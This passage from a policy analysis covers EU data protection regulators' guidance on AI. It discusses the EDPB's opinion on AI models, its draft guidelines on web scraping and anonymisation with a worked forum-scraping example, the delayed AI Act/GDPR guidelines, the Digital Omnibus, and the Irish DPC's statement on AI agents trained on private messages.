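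Large cases can still take years. In September 2026 the Irish DPA fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, more than six years after announcing an inquiry into the subject in February 2020. Under the new regulation, a case of that kind should reach a draft decision within 27 months, even with the extension. The Google case is only one example, but it fits the complaint about slow investigations of technology companies that led to the Vienna Statement.

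Statistics on cross-border enforcement should improve. Article 34 of the new regulation covers them, and the Board's work programme includes preparing for this.

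## Guidance on AI and joint work on the EU's digital laws

The Board planned some of its AI guidance itself and wrote some because a DPA asked for it. The planned items appear in the work programmes, under the strategy's pillars 1 and 3. The table shows the two items that deal with AI directly and two general ones that matter a great deal to AI developers. All four were in the 2024–2025 programme, and the Board carried them over into the programme for 2026–2027.

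| Planned guidelines | Progress by the end of 2025 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web scraping for generative AI | No draft | Draft; consultation closed on 30 October |
| AI Act and GDPR | No draft | Apparently still no published draft |
| Anonymisation | No draft | Draft; consultation closed on 30 October |
| Legitimate interest | Draft of October 2024 | Final version adopted on 10 November |

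### What the Irish DPA asked

The Board's most important text on AI so far was not on the list. In September 2024 the Irish DPA used Article 64(2) to ask for an opinion on AI models, which started the legal clock. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, about three and a half months later. It answered three questions:

- **When is an AI model anonymous?** DPAs have to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people behind the data, or extract their data by querying it.
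- **Can a developer rely on legitimate interest?** Yes, both to build a model and to use it, if it passes the usual three-part test.
- **What if the developer trained the model unlawfully?** This can make later use of the model unlawful too, unless the developer has properly anonymised it. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how it came about.

The opinion gave DPAs a common starting point but included little about how developers may collect training data. The Board left that subject to the guidelines on web scraping.

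### Scraping a forum, step by step

The EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July 2026, almost 27 months after the plenary at which no DPA had offered to lead the drafting. Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026).

The draft applies to private companies that scrape websites to train or fine-tune generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped. In October the Board added a four-page summary that addresses the developer as "you". The summary came with less than three weeks of the consultation left (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*), but it is the kind of short, practical text that the members promised in Helsinki.

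Suppose a small company wants to train a chatbot on posts from public forums so that it can answer questions about home repairs. The company has no contact with the people who wrote the posts, so it cannot realistically ask for their consent. The Board does not accept that people consent to AI training by posting in public. The company will therefore probably have to rely on legitimate interest.

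The developer first states its interest. This should be easy for a chatbot, because the Board has already accepted developing one as a legitimate interest. A developer that does not yet know what its model will be used for can refer to a broader aim, such as commercial development or scientific research. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the 2024 opinion had not addressed cases where the model's use is still unknown.

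The company then has to show that it needs the personal data. It could limit its crawler to the repair sections and not the forum's general chat, where people talk about their families and health. It probably does not need usernames or profile pictures. It also has to consider whether synthetic or pseudonymised data (with names replaced by codes, for example) would be enough. The Board does not forbid training on large amounts of data, but a developer that scrapes "a wide part of the internet" may find it hard to pass this part of the test.

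Finally, the company weighs its interest against those of the people who posted. Much depends on what they could reasonably expect. In one of the Board's examples, users can expect scraping because the platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells them that it might happen. In another, scraping is outside their reasonable expectations because the platform says it does not allow AI training on their data and blocks scrapers with a CAPTCHA and robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

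Many forums fall between these examples. A forum may be open to everyone but have told its users nothing about scraping, or have a robots.txt file but no policy on AI. The age of the posts should also matter. The Board notes that people may have become more aware in recent years that others can use what they publish, but this is a weak reason to scrape a post from 2012.

The company must also consider what could happen to the posters. A chatbot connected to a web search tool might help someone identify a person who meant to stay anonymous, and people who feel watched may stop posting freely. Once the company has trained its model, it cannot easily delete anyone's data from it. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) describes several safeguards that can shift the balance in the developer's favour:

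- leaving out sensitive publications and sites used mainly by minors
- collecting only pages that are available without a login, and only from a limited period
- publishing an up-to-date list of the scraped sites
- letting people opt out, ideally before the scraping starts
- removing or replacing names and other identifiers
- reducing the risk that the model memorises posts and repeats them

With such measures, the repair chatbot has a good chance of passing the balancing test. In one of the Board's examples, a developer of a text-based system generally passes if it uses only freely accessible sources where people clearly made their posts public, excludes copyrighted content, guards against memorisation and names its sources. A company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator fails if it does nothing more to protect the data or prevent unlawful reuse.

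The company also has to tell people what it is doing with their data. It may be exempt from writing to each of them if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Board accepts this exemption for twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers, but not for a recent, closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses are in the data. The company must publish a privacy policy in either case.

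Even if the company sets its filters carefully, some posts will contain health details or political views. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data. For small amounts collected unintentionally, the Board draws on a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited the operator's duties to what lies within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer can rely on this reasoning only if it tries to keep such data out, deletes what it finds, tests whether users can extract any that remains from the model, and keeps checking the model's output after launch.

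### When the GDPR does not apply

A company does not have to pass any of these tests for anonymous data, because the GDPR covers only personal data. On the same day as the scraping draft, the Board adopted draft Guidelines 02/2026 on how to tell anonymous data from personal data. Data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. This "may vary from one entity to another", according to the Board's announcement, reproduced in IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The Board takes account of a 2025 judgment by the Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. For example, if a forum replaces usernames with codes and gives the result to a researcher, the forum can still look up who is who, but the researcher may not be able to.

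Secure Privacy's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* (2026) lists three criteria from the draft. It must not be possible to isolate a person's record, to link it with other data, or to infer information about the person. An organisation can treat data as anonymous if they meet all three. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the organisation first has to analyse the risk of re-identification more closely.

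Forum posts would often not be anonymous even if the repair company deleted the usernames, because anyone can put a sentence into a search engine and may find the original post and its author. Even if the company anonymises the posts perfectly, it has to comply with the GDPR when it collects them, since they are still personal data at that point. Anonymisation would mainly help it later. If the finished model is anonymous too, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, though it still applies to personal data that users type into it.

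### Too strict or too lenient?

Hinfey (2026), in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, objects to the weight that the Board gives to robots.txt. She is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools. She argues that platforms write robots.txt files to manage automated traffic and that their users have no say in them. A platform may therefore block scrapers from a post that the user wants everyone to read. In her view, the presence of the file should not amount to a prohibition if its absence does not amount to consent.

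This argument is only partly convincing. The Board uses the file as evidence of what users could expect, and a person can reasonably expect a platform to keep scrapers out even if they didn't choose the setting. Hinfey's point about competition is stronger. A large platform could block its rivals and still train its own AI on the same posts, or license them to a partner. The draft does not cover an organisation's use of its own data, so it gives rivals detailed guidance on what they should leave alone but gives the platform none, although the GDPR still applies to the platform.

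The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in the United States thinks the draft is too lenient. In comments submitted on 30 October, it urged the Board to state more firmly when companies cannot lawfully scrape data for AI training, which EPIC believes is nearly always. It also criticised the draft for leaving out data brokers that do not intend to train AI themselves. These brokers often sell scraped datasets for many purposes, and the Board's advice on what to do before scraping would not cover them. A developer that buys such a dataset has its own duties, but by then the data has already been collected.

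Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, raises what may be the most difficult problem. A search engine can remove a result about someone on request, but an AI developer can at best stop its model from showing the person's data, which remain in the model. The firm therefore doubts that the 2019 judgment fits. It also doubts that output filters should count for much in the balancing test, because they show that the developer has made an effort but don't undo the use of the data. Developers would find it much harder to rely on legitimate interest if the Board fully accepted this argument. Under the Board's current approach, people have to trust filters that the Board acknowledges have limits.

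Privacy World also asks how a DPA can judge whether a developer has respected copyright, as the Board's favourable example requires. Civil courts normally decide such disputes, and the AI Act makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising copyright opt-outs for general-purpose AI models.

### The missing guidelines on the AI Act

The Board and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, while the GDPR protects the rights of the people whose data an organisation uses, so a company that complies with one may still break the other.

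Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the Board, described the plans at a conference in Dublin in mid-2026. According to *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026), she expected a general but practical text with concrete examples. Documents a company prepares for transparency under the AI Act could help it show that it complies with the GDPR. An organisation that needs both a DPIA and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment might be able to combine them in one document, as the Catalan template already does.

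The guidelines are also to cover bias detection. Checking whether a CV-ranking tool disadvantages disabled applicants may require knowing which applicants are disabled, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, adds two topics: automated decisions and responsibility along the supply chain. The second would matter to the recruitment agency that depends on its vendor for evidence about errors.

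The expected date has moved several times. In November 2025, the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, announced that the guidelines would come in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, an EU official promised a draft "in the coming months" and said that it would not wait for changes to the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). At the time of the Dublin conference, the two institutions were still drafting the guidelines. Roccia thought that a first version could come soon and a final one by the end of the year.

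No public draft had appeared by early December. With a normal consultation, a final version before 2027 is practically impossible. Disagreement may have contributed to the delay. MLex's *EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay* mentions tensions before the Commission and the DPAs decided to "closely cooperate" on the text.

The Board has made more progress on the other digital laws. It wrote its DSA guidelines alone and finished them a year after the first draft. They have some relevance to AI because platforms use recommender systems to choose what people see. The Board considers that showing someone particular content can count as an automated decision under the GDPR, notably if it can have serious consequences for them. If a user switches to recommendations without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile that user.

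The Board is preparing the guidelines on the DMA jointly with the Commission, like those on the AI Act. They published a draft in October 2025, and Talus (2026) still cited that draft in a letter to the Commission on 5 May 2026. Her letter is an example of the cooperation in practice. The Commission was deciding how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must share search data with competing search engines, and asked the Board to comment on the planned anonymisation. The Board pointed out that the measures concerned only the person who typed the search. The GDPR also protects a person whose name is searched for, such as a neighbour.

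Joint work seems slower, though two laws are too few to prove it. The AI Act was also changing while the Board and the Commission were trying to explain it.

### Interpreting laws that are changing

The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus in two main parts, and the part on the AI Act is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulation postpones the duties for most high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027. The delay gives the Board and the Commission another year to publish guidelines before many companies need them.

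The new law also allows organisations to use sensitive data to find and correct bias in more AI systems than before, but only where this is strictly necessary. The Commission had wanted to relax that condition. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the Board and the EDPS asked lawmakers to keep it, and they did. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool therefore cannot collect data on disability just because they might be useful. It first has to consider whether it could detect the bias without them, for example with synthetic data.

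The part on the GDPR is still a proposal, and the member states and Parliament have to settle a common text before anything changes. The slides from Dublin summarise four of the Commission's original proposals that matter for AI:

- Whether data are personal would depend more explicitly on who holds them.
- Developers could rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI, with extra safeguards and an unconditional right for people to opt out.
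- They could use sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite precautions, under specific conditions.
- A company could more easily justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it.

In February 2026, the Board and the EDPS issued an opinion strongly urging lawmakers not to change the definition of personal data. They argued that the proposed change went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow what the GDPR protects. They saw no need for a special rule on legitimate interest, since developers can already rely on it. They were more open to an exception for leftover sensitive data, but wanted clearer limits.

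Lawmakers could make parts of the Board's new drafts outdated. The Board treats an opt-out as one of several safeguards that a scraper can offer, but the Commission's proposal would make it compulsory. A new definition of personal data would affect the anonymisation guidelines even more, because it could change the question they are meant to answer. Developers are already scraping websites, so it makes sense for the Board to publish guidance now and revise it later rather than wait for the final text.

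### AI agents

The work programme for 2026–2027 does not list AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence, such as sorting emails or booking a trip. Some DPAs have started their own work on them. The French DPA published guidance on agentic systems in July 2026, according to Slaughter and May. In September the Irish DPA, the Data Protection Commission, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI since 2021. The Irish DPA expects more cases that involve agents, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

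On 4 December 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that it had raised "critical data protection concerns" with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) does not name the companies. Several of them had planned to train their models on data that an agent or similar tool extracts from private messages. After talks with the DPC, they have committed not to do so.

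If a man in Madrid connects an AI agent to his email account, the agent can also read what his sister wrote to him about her divorce. She has not agreed to this and probably does not know about it. The Irish DPA considers training on such messages a serious intrusion into both people's privacy and a breach of the GDPR. It is slightly less absolute about health data and other sensitive information, which companies may use for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data, but the talks continue.

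The DPA obtained these commitments within weeks, much faster than a formal inquiry or a set of guidelines, and before the companies had carried out their plans. But it has not published the commitments, so outsiders cannot check their wording or know which products they cover. The commitments also bind only the companies that made them. A developer without an establishment in the EU could face the same question from any DPA, and the Board has not yet given the DPAs a common answer.

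The statement mainly concerns training. It does not settle the terms on which an agent may read the sister's emails to answer them, or who is responsible if the agent forwards them to the wrong person. The Irish DPA says it will continue to examine agents together with the other DPAs.
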